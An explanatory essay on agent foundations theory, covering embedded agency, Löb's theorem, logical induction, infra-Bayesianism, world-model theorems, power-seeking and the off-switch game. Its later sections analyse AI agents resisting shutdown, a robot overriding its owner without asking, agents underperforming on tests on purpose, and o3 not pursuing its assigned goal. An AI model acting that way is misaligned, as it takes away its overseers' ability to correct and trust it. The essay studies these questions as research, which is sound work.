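Demski and Garrabrant don't object to AIXI because it can't run. Their complaint is that it leaves out several problems altogether.

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy is an embedded agent. She lives inside the environment she is trying to change, is smaller than it, and is made of the same stuff, so it can alter her. She has to choose actions although her choice is itself a fact about the world, model a world too big to fit in her head, trust improved versions of herself, and keep parts of herself from working against her. The last problem can arise by accident, because a search over a rich enough set of possibilities may turn up something that pursues a goal of its own. Demski and Garrabrant describe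 this danger but have no theorems about it, and the problem remains open.

AIXI's separation from its world is clearest when something threatens the machine that runs it. AIXI can predict that its screen will go dark and its rewards will stop, and its mathematics leaves some probability for the interaction to end. But in all its hypotheses, its actions come from outside the environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that AIXI takes its policy to be fixed, so that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. AIXI therefore cannot represent its own destruction as damage to the process that chooses its actions. If an engineer offered it a small reward to let him replace its processor with one that acts at random, AIXI would probably accept, because its plans for every later step assume that it will still be choosing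 the best action.

An obvious repair is to let a single program predict the agent's actions along with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail even in a simple world where the reward at each step equals the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the repaired agent never reliably learns this rule, although the original AIXI does. These sequences are adversarial, and nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would produce one. Rescaling the predictions so that the probabilities add up to one restores learning in every deterministic computable world. The problem of representing the agent as part of its world is therefore partly solved, and more elaborate versions of AIXI do better.

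### Taking five dollars instead of ten

An agent that understands its own workings can have trouble with even the easiest choice. Suppose it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it already knows that it will take the $10, then the probability that it takes the $5 is zero, and

P(outcome | takes $5) = P(outcome and takes $5) / P(takes $5) = 0/0.

Expected utility gives no answer about the $5, but an agent that reasons by proof can do worse and take it. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a program with access to its own code and the code of its world. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take $5 I get *x*, and if I take $10 I get *y*". If it finds one with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

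What goes wrong depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable" from some set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic. Löb's theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

In words, if the axioms prove that P is true if it's provable, they also prove P. This is surprising because "if P is provable, it's true" sounds harmless. The result follows from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose the axioms prove □P → P, and we add "P is false" to them. The enlarged set proves that the original axioms can't prove P. But if they can't prove P, adding "P is false" to them creates no contradiction, so the enlarged set has proved its own consistency. Gödel showed that only an inconsistent set can do this. "P is false" therefore contradicts the original axioms, so they prove P.

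Now let P be the sentence "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true, so the second half is true as well.
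4. Hence P is true if it is provable, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent's proof that taking $10 would bring nothing is correct, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10. More time to think won't help, since the proof contains no error to find.

Some repairs work in this case but not in general. An agent that looks at short proofs first will take the $10, because the proofs that lead to the right choice are very short here, but in a more complicated world the misleading proof may be shorter. Another repair is to make the agent slightly unsure what it will do. But if only a cosmic ray damaging its circuits could make it turn right, it might avoid turning right because it would expect to be damaged if it did.

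The agent could also occasionally try each action at random and observe the result. This often works, but it can teach the wrong lesson when other people respond to the agent's character. Someone applying to be a security guard might steal once at random, have the employer overlook the lapse, and conclude that stealing is profitable. But the same employer would never hire an applicant who planned to steal.

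Meulemans and colleagues avoid dividing by zero in a different way. Their agent is uncertain which program it is running, so it considers every action possible, and it treats its choice as evidence about what kind of universe it lives in. But they also prove that for any fixed way of behaving, some set of beliefs makes that behaviour look best. For example, if the agent believes that taking the $10 would show that it lives in a universe where $10 is worthless, it never takes the $10 and never finds out whether that belief is true. This is much like the original trap, with probabilities in place of proofs. It remains an open problem how an agent should reason about what would happen if it acted differently.

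### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for an agent that wants to build a better version of itself. Suppose Agent 1 acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is considering an Agent 2 that reasons from the same axioms and follows the same rule. Agent 1 can't predict everything a smarter agent will do, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever Agent 2 proves safe really is safe:

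□(action *x* is safe) → action *x* is safe, for every action *x*.

If Agent 1's axioms prove this guarantee, then by Löb's theorem they also prove "action *x* is safe" for every *x*, even disastrous ones. So an agent with sound axioms can never prove the guarantee, even though it is true. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Agent 1 can prove the guarantee for a successor with suitably weaker axioms, but that successor would need a still weaker one, and so on. A self-improving agent would have to give up some reasoning power with each generation.

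Trusting successors without proof can also fail. In the procrastination paradox, an agent has to press a button at some point and is satisfied once it is sure that it or a later version will do so. Each day's version trusts the next day's to press the button, so no version ever does.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, by 2019 researchers had positive results only for limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for a "good enough" outcome rather than the best. Stuart Armstrong had noticed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, because Löb's theorem is about proof and an agent can be highly confident of something without proving it. He didn't show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that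 maximise expected utility, so the obstacle is partly solved. Meulemans and colleagues still list safe self-modification among the open problems in their wide-ranging theory.

### A distant digit of π

The problem of logical uncertainty arises, for example, when someone has to bet without a computer on whether the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7. They should presumably put the chance at about 10 per cent. But the digit follows from the definition of π, so ordinary probability theory requires a probability of either 0 or 1.

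Simply relaxing that requirement doesn't work. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable method can assign probabilities to all mathematical sentences consistently with a rich enough set of axioms. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if an agent starts with inconsistent probabilities and corrects them as proofs come in, the probabilities can swing back and forth forever.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) solves much of this problem with a kind of stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. Prices change each day as a theorem prover proves or disproves more sentences. The market is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time (roughly, efficiently) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

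If the market keeps pricing the sentences "the 10th digit of π is a 7", "the 100th digit is a 7", "the 1,000th digit is a 7" and so on at 15 cents, a trader can sell one share in each. If one digit in ten is a 7, the trader receives $15 and pays out $10 for every 100 shares. That $5 profit per hundred shares adds up without limit, which the criterion forbids, so the price has to approach 10 cents unless some efficient method predicts the digits better. If "the digit is a 7" and "the digit isn't a 7" together cost 90 cents, a trader can buy both and be sure of a dollar, so the two prices have to approach a total of $1.

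Some sentences can never be proved or disproved, so a share in one would never pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the market values a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that fits the basic rules of logic and what the prover has settled so far. An unprovable sentence can therefore keep a price well above zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it considers more of the possible traders, limits how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which all of them together can gain almost nothing. They prove that a logical inductor:

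- learns patterns in which sentences are true, often long before it could check the sentences one by one;
- settles on the right frequencies for sentences that look random, like those about the digits of π;
- has accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, even for sentences such as "the market prices this sentence below 50 cents", where the price settles extremely close to 50 cents.

The guarantees apply to the long run and place little constraint on prices on any particular day. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the market would still count as a logical inductor. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It only forms beliefs, and doesn't give an agent a way to choose actions or work out the results of an action it won't take. Logical uncertainty is therefore largely solved as a problem about what ideal beliefs look like in the long run, but not for an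 agent that has to act in a limited time.

### Agents that predict each other

Two AIXIs can't model each other properly, because AIXI considers only computable environments and a world with another AIXI in it isn't computable. Ordinary programs that try to predict each other by simulation also fail, because each has to simulate the other simulating it, without end.

In 2015, researchers including Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way round this with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult it. A machine could use the oracle to predict which of two outputs it is more likely to give and then give the other, making the oracle's answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random, so the machine gives each output half the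 time and neither is more likely.

Agents with such an oracle, including a version of AIXI, can assign some probability to one another's actual behaviour. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter and others, builds on an earlier proof that a computer can approximate such an oracle ever more closely, although it can't determine how close the approximation is. Wyeth and Hutter think this version of AIXI deserves more attention, partly because nobody has shown that the original can be approximated this closely. They point out that this version still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat a chance to improve itself.

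Meulemans and colleagues take this further with an agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else. The agent gives more weight to simpler explanations, and a universe with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents. So the agent expects others like it to act as it does.

Meulemans and colleagues' agent cooperates when it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The standard argument treats the copy's choice as fixed. Defecting then gets 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects, so both players defect and get 1. Meulemans and colleagues' agent expects its copy to match whatever it does, so it compares the 3 points for cooperating with the 1 point for defecting.

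Mutual prediction is therefore solved for ideal agents, but only if they all consult the same oracle. Any practical approximation will probably lose the guarantee, and Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether the benefits would then fade gradually or vanish.

### Worlds too large to imagine

Bayesian reasoning works well if the truth is among the hypotheses an agent starts with, but an agent smaller than its world can't count on that. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives the example of an agent that assumes it is watching a biased coin, when the actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the first seven flips the agent has seen five heads, and the standard rule gives the next flip a (5 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 67 per cent chance of heads. The next eight flips are all tails. At the end of each run, the agent gives odds of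 about two to one in favour of the side that is about to stop coming up, and it goes on doing so forever.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to deal with this. In their theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, which describes part of the world and leaves the rest open. The agent judges each action by its worst expected result within the set. The agent can still hold several such hypotheses and learn which to trust, so it assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open.

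Gelb illustrates the difference with a bet. Omega, an excellent predictor, asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Bob wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong, which looks like a good bet. But Omega knows what Bob will answer and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right about both, so his expected result is

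0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475.

If Bob insists that his answer can't affect which question is asked or what is true, he will keep accepting the offers. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. She declines because, in the worst case, she would lose money on average by accepting.

The theory also handles some puzzles that defeat the two standard decision theories. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, while evidential decision theory also counts what the action is a sign of. In one puzzle from *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, your house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost you $1 million. A blackmailer who can predict you sends a letter that demands $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't. The evidential theory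 recommends paying, because paying is a sign that there are no termites. But compare the average cost of the two policies:

Always pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Never pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Paying the blackmailer does nothing about termites and mostly attracts letters. An agent following the causal theory correctly refuses to pay, but it does badly in Newcomb's problem, where a box contains $1 million only if a perfect predictor expects you to leave behind a second box that holds $1,000. The causal agent takes both boxes because the prediction is already made, and ends up with $1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses the blackmailer and leaves the $1,000. Its model has a branch for each policy that the predictor might have expected. If the agent acts against the prediction in a branch, that branch becomes a contradiction and is assigned zero loss, so an agent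 that prepares for the worst can ignore it.

Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) brings the theory closer to ordinary machine learning. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than the best policy would have. The paper extends a leading general theory of regret to infra-Bayesian hypotheses, though with slightly looser bounds. Its algorithm forms beliefs through a betting market much like logical induction's and uses them to choose actions. In *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, they take the similarity to logical induction as a sign that they are on the right path, but they expect a full treatment of logical uncertainty to require agents that reason about their own reasoning.

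A year later, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) presented the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with $10 and $1 in place of the large sums and a predictor that is right with probability α. Taking one box earns $10α on average and taking both earns $(10(1 − α) + 1), so taking one is better when α is above 0.55. The agent switched from two boxes to one at that threshold, though it knew the rules in advance and had nothing to learn.

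A harder test had two levers, one giving 1 point 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In risky worlds, pulling the better lever also occasionally lost the agent 1,000 points. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1 per cent hit a catastrophe in 65 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct probability did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian agent.

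The Bayesian agent in the first comparison did so badly only because it greatly underestimated the danger. The regret figures imply that each pull of the dangerous lever had about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, for an average loss of 10 points. If *p* is the agent's probability that the world is risky, the dangerous lever is worth 0.7 − 10*p* and the other 0.3, so a Bayesian agent would avoid the dangerous lever whenever *p* was above 4 per cent. Infra-Bayesian caution therefore helps most when designers badly underestimate a danger but still include it among the agent's hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues' agent also handles only small problems in which one choice doesn't affect the next. The problem of reasoning about a world too large to model is partly solved in theory, but work on agents that could use the solution has barely begun.

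## What can be proved about any capable agent

Developers don't design language models to approximate AIXI or a logical inductor, so theorems about those ideals may not apply to language models. Other theorems show that any system that does well enough at certain tasks must have certain properties, regardless of who built it or how it works inside. Wentworth calls these selection theorems because training and evolution both select for performance. They can apply to systems that nobody wrote by hand, if those systems meet the theorems' conditions.

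### The good regulator theorem

An early attempt came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that nobody can control a system well without modelling it. They hoped this would give brain science a theoretical basis, since the brain is a regulator that helps an animal survive.

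Suppose S is the weather outside a house, R is what the heating does in response, and Z is the resulting temperature indoors. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes Z as predictable as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

H(Z) = Σ P(z) × log₂(1/P(z)).

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of weather. In two of them, the heating always brings the house to 20°C. In the third, a coin flip decides whether it brings the house to 20°C or 25°C. The house is then at 20°C five-sixths of the time, and the entropy of its temperature is 0.65 bits. If the heating always used the 20°C setting in the third kind of weather, the entropy would be zero.

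The proof generalises this example. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same weather, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever outcome is more common overall. So the best regulator produces a single outcome for each kind of weather. If two settings lead to that outcome, choosing between them at random adds needless complexity, so a simplest regulator always uses the same one. Its action is therefore a fixed function of the weather, and Conant and Ashby call such a function a model.

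This is a very weak sense of "model". If a house reaches 20°C in any weather as long as the heating is on, the best regulator always leaves the heating on, and this fixed policy counts as a model of the weather. *A straightforward explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that a thermostat which reliably heats a room to 350°F (177°C) also counts as a good regulator, because the temperature only has to be predictable. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) concludes that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models.

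Wentworth repaired the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* by giving the regulator a memory. Suppose a night nurse has to write the shortest possible handover note without knowing which decisions the day doctor will face. If the possible decisions are varied enough, the note has to contain everything the nurse has learned about the patient's condition. Wentworth proves that a regulator in this position must store the equivalent of a full set of probabilities for the system's state. But the proof assumes that the regulator makes optimal decisions and stores no more than it needs, neither of which is true of real AI systems.

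A developer can do very little with the original theorem, because a controller's consistent responses don't show what information it contains. Wentworth's version at least suggests looking for a model wherever a system has to compress its observations before it is clear which information it will need.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a much stronger definition. For them, a world model is an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. They prove that an agent's choices reveal such a model under the following assumptions:

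- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state, has at least two possible actions, and doesn't choose at random.
- On every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have.

A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works, how it was trained, or whether its preferences are coherent.

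Their method turns goals into questions. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens with probability *p*. Its developer gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press a green button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times; or
- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

The robot can't control how often the door opens, so it does best by pressing the button for the more likely result. The developer sets *k* to 0, then 1, then 2 and so on, and notes the value at which the robot switches from red to green. If *p* is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35 per cent and the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent. The best possible robot therefore switches at *k* = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. A door with a *p* of 0.68 would make the robot switch at the same value, so the developer needs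 more pushes to tell the two doors apart.

The error in the estimate p̂ is at most

|p̂ − *p*| ≤ √[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Each push adds two steps to the goal and the button adds one, so 100 pushes make *n* = 201. If *p* is 0.7 and the robot always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate, the error is at most

√[ 0.42 / (200 × 0.9) ] ≈ 0.048.

The estimate must therefore be between about 0.65 and 0.75. A robot that achieves only 10 per cent of the best possible rate gives an equally accurate estimate with 900 pushes. Even a bad agent must know a lot about its world if it never falls below a fixed fraction of the best possible rate on very long goals.

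The bound is less useful for rare events. If the door comes off its hinges once in every 1,000 pushes, the bound for 100 pushes is 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself, so the robot could treat the accident as impossible and still meet every condition. This gap matters for safety because many serious accidents are rare.

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents with only one-step goals need no world model. A robot that only has to open a door on its next move needs to know that pushing works more often than pulling, but not how often either works.

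The assumption about every goal is hard to meet. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely on some goals. The theorem guarantees nothing in that case, but the researchers' method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent which neither randomises nor remembers will fall below any fixed fraction of the best possible performance on some sufficiently long goal. They propose certifying an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, but their algorithm needs that transition's true probability as an input, so it can only check whether an agent knows something its developer already knows.

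*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes the remaining assumptions. It extends the result to agents that choose at random and see only part of their environment, and shows that competence at far fewer goals is enough.

For small simulated worlds, developers now have a practical way to extract a model. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from an agent's own estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. Suppose an agent values an open door at 10, a shut door at 2, and pushing at 7.6. If its values are consistent, then

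10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 7.6, so *p* = 0.7.

More possible results mean more unknowns, and each further goal the agent has learned supplies another equation. Using only four goals, Letcher and colleagues recovered an accurate model from an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to target positions. They then trained new policies inside that model that were nearly optimal at reaching particular speeds, which the original agent had never trained to do. An agent may therefore contain enough knowledge for tasks that its developers never gave it.

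A developer could use this to find mistakes in a simulated robot's picture of its world before deploying it. Doing the same for a language model would be much harder, because nobody has a list of the states of the open world.

A more basic limitation for alignment is that the theorem lets us measure an agent's beliefs only once we know its goal, which is usually what we most want to find out. Richens and colleagues point out that planning works out actions from a goal and a world model, while their method works out the world model from actions and a goal. o3 did not pursue the goal it was given when METR asked it for a fast kernel, and a system like that might press the green button for reasons that have nothing to do with the door.

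### Prediction as betting

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that an agent be competent at every goal with the requirement that it be competent on average. Nayebi expresses regret as a fraction of the best possible success rate. An agent can do terribly on some tasks as long as its average regret is low.

The tasks are bets. An agent has to say whether some event will follow a given series of actions, and it succeeds if it is right. Suppose the event has a 90 per cent chance of happening. Betting "yes" wins 90 per cent of the time and betting "no" wins 10 per cent, so an agent that bets "no" a fraction *w* of the time has a regret of

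*w* × (0.9 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.89*w*.

If its regret on such bets is 2 per cent, it makes the wrong bet only about 2.3 per cent of the time. But if the event has a 51 per cent chance, an agent with the same regret could make the wrong bet half the time. Low regret therefore shows that an agent can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but is little evidence that it can do so when the chances are nearly even.

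Nayebi then applies this to agents that can't see everything. Suppose a delivery robot stands in front of a closed door. An hour ago it saw a caretaker either unlock the door or lock it. The door now has a 90 per cent chance of opening if the caretaker unlocked it and a 10 per cent chance if the caretaker locked it, but it looks the same in both cases. A robot that remembers what it saw can win 90 per cent of its bets on whether the door will open. If the two cases are equally common, a robot that has forgotten wins 50 per cent, whatever it bets, so its regret is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.9, or 44 per cent. A robot whose average regret is 4.4 per cent can have forgotten the caretaker's action in at most a tenth of such cases.

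Richens and colleagues left open what agents must know about things they can't see. Nayebi's answer is that an agent must retain whatever helps it predict the observable effects of its actions. This answer is necessarily limited, because different hidden mechanisms can produce exactly the same observations.

Simple bets also show only whether a probability is above or below one half. To measure it more finely, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the event to a 60 per cent lottery but not to a 70 per cent one, it presumably puts the event's probability between the two. With *K* different lotteries and an average regret of δ, the average squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4*K*²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 1 per cent, this bound is 0.0225, or a typical error of up to 15 percentage points.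 So even quite good performance can leave an agent's beliefs rather uncertain.

In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (2026), Nayebi uses a thermostat to illustrate the limit of these results. A thermostat succeeds at its immediate task by comparing the temperature with a set point, without predicting what will happen next. One-step goals therefore don't require a world model, and in general an agent need not represent any distinction that its tasks never test.

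Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tasks and remember nothing unnecessary, some translation exists between their memories. This would be useful for interpreting AI systems if real ones remembered only what they needed. But the translation could be arbitrarily complicated, and a large neural network probably stores a lot that a particular set of tasks doesn't require.

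A developer could use Nayebi's approach today to design memory tests, by building pairs of situations that look alike but call for opposite bets. If the agent does well, it must have kept the relevant information. But a poor result doesn't prove that it lacks the information, since it may be bad at planning or failing on purpose. To calculate regret, the developer also has to know the best possible success rate, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible in ordinary office work.

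### Do capable agents seek power?

The theorems so far concern what agents know, but *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concerns what they will do. Suppose an agent can go left, where there is one end state, or right, where it can choose between two. Each end state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that going right is best is two-thirds.

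The exact distribution doesn't matter. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them to the end states. The 3 is on the left in two of these and on the right in four. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, in environments with this kind of symmetry, the best policy for most reward functions keeps more options open.

They measure power, roughly, as the reward an agent could obtain on average if it didn't yet know which rewards it would face. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the single state on the left is worth 1/2 on average and the better of the two on the right is worth 2/3, so going right gives the agent more power. The theorem isn't true by definition, because gaining power can be a detour. In an example from the paper's appendix, going north gives a power of 3/4 and going north-east gives 2/3, but north is less often the best move.

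The worrying case is an agent whose developers want to switch it off. If being switched off is one end state and staying on leads to 99 others, staying on is best for 99 per cent of random rewards. This is true even if the agent has no desire to survive, because it can't reach the other 99 end states once it is off.

The main objection is that trained systems don't follow optimal policies for random rewards. Developers choose the rewards, and can reward a system for shutting down when asked. Training also stops well short of the best policy, and the learned policy depends on which behaviours happened to occur during training. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result to nearly optimal policies but doesn't address the other differences.

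Turner himself later cautioned against treating the theorem as evidence about trained systems. Like Levine, he has argued that a trained network need not pursue its reward. His caution seems logically right to me, since counting possible reward functions doesn't establish how likely training is to produce any particular one. Still, if a system plans well for an outcome that has nothing to do with being switched off, staying on will usually help it achieve that outcome.

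A developer can apply the theory directly to small simulated worlds, where software can calculate how much power each action gives and how often that action is optimal. That could reveal a reward function that accidentally makes avoiding the off switch worthwhile. For a large language model, the calculation would require a list of end states and a distribution over goals, and nobody has either.

### When an agent leaves its off switch alone

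*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor causes its own shutdown, and that otherwise does its job well. The best-known formal treatment, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), models a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can take an action without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

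Suppose the robot is considering booking a flight. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the booking is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, the expected values are:

Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot should wait, because the person will stop the booking exactly when it would do harm. More generally, if *u* is the unknown value of the action, waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)]. This is at least as much as acting, which is worth E[*u*], or switching off, which is worth 0.

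The advantage of waiting comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, confirm that in their version of the game a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. If the robot knows that the booking is worth 10, it gains nothing by waiting, and it loses something if the person might press the switch by mistake.

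Human error makes the result much less reassuring. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−10) × *e* = 6 − 10*e*,

which beats acting at once only if *e* is below 40 per cent. If the robot becomes 95 per cent sure that the booking is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it should wait only if the person errs less than 5 per cent of the time. In this example, the robot defers only to someone who is wrong less often than it would be. A more capable robot may therefore have less reason to defer, and a confident robot that is mistaken won't defer when it should.

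*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) replaces the original game's typically unrealistic assumptions about human error and the robot's beliefs with an analysis that covers any pattern of error and any beliefs. It shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds private information. For example, a robot that has seen a storm warning its owner hasn't might expect the owner to stop it from cancelling a trip, and so cancel it without asking, for the owner's own good. Sharing more information doesn't reliably prevent this, because giving either side more information can make the robot wait for the owner more often or less often.

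All these versions assume that the robot is trying to do what is best for the person, which is a large part of what alignment is meant to achieve. The game shows how such a robot should treat its off switch, but not how to train a robot to be like this. A developer can still use the calculation to decide when a software agent should ask for approval, by comparing the agent's error rate on a type of action with its users' error rate. This requires honest estimates of both rates, and a check outside the agent's control in case the agent is overconfident.

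Thornley has proposed a solution that relies on the preferential gaps he discusses in his work on coherence rather than on uncertainty. An agent that has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one has no reason to give up anything to change the date, but developers would have to train that pattern of preferences into it and keep it there.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the formal arguments for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown need substantial further assumptions and evidence, and that the technical remedies make systems perform considerably worse. Developers therefore need to test how strongly their own systems resist shutdown before deciding whether a remedy is worth the loss in performance.

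## Whether intelligence has simple laws

The theorems about world models suggest that some general laws hold for any capable agent. The dispute over how far such laws go is much older. In 2018 Richard Ngo traced his doubts about agent foundations to his disagreement with a view he called "realism about rationality", which holds that intelligence is more like momentum than like biological fitness.

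### Momentum and fitness

An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity. Total momentum stays the same in a collision, so people can answer questions about the collision while knowing almost nothing about the objects except their masses and velocities. If a 10-tonne railway wagon moving at 3 m/s couples to a stationary 5-tonne wagon, the pair moves off at (10 × 3)/15 = 2 m/s, whatever the wagons are carrying.

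An organism's fitness is roughly the number of descendants it can expect to have. Biologists need the concept, but nobody can calculate an animal's fitness from a short list of simpler traits. A thick white coat helps a polar bear but would be a burden in a rainforest. Ngo argued that there is no simple formula to find, because fitness depends on practically everything about an animal's body, genes and surroundings.

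Ngo thought intelligence was probably closer to fitness, because human minds, animal minds and neural networks are all messy. He granted that people can do many things evolution never prepared them for, which might suggest a simple underlying principle. But rabbits also did very well in Australia, where they didn't evolve, and that doesn't mean there is a simple formula for their fitness.

If intelligence is like momentum, a short theory might cover systems that nobody has built yet, but if it is like evolutionary fitness, researchers may learn more by studying particular systems. Rohin Shah argues by analogy that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should give one to an animal and see what happens, rather than study what makes animals evolutionarily fit.

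After a long exchange with Abram Demski, Ngo restated his point by asking how much perfect rationality, the limit of ever greater intelligence, can reveal about the AI systems people worry about. Einstein learned a great deal by imagining ever higher speeds, but it is less clear that Darwin would have learned anything by imagining a perfectly fit animal that lives forever and has unlimited offspring, because the idea barely makes sense. Ngo worried that AIXI and other ideal agents are like that animal.

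This objection is better than the original because it allows for a theory of intelligence and disputes only where to look for it. Demski replied that agent foundations inherited the perfectly rational agent from Bayesian decision theory, and that its researchers have mostly been trying to break down that ideal. Logical induction, for example, describes how a reasoner with limited resources improves. Ngo doubted that anyone could make much progress by starting from an incoherent ideal and making it more realistic. Demski thought the starting point had already proved useful, since probability theory began with gambling and is now used throughout statistics.

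### What an exact theory of evolution predicts

Vanessa Kosoy objected that fitness was a poor example, because biologists do study evolution with mathematics. One of their most general results is the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄.

Here *z* is any measurable trait, *w* is an individual's number of offspring, Δ*z* is the average difference in *z* between its offspring and itself, and a bar means an average over the population. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of offspring differing from their parents.

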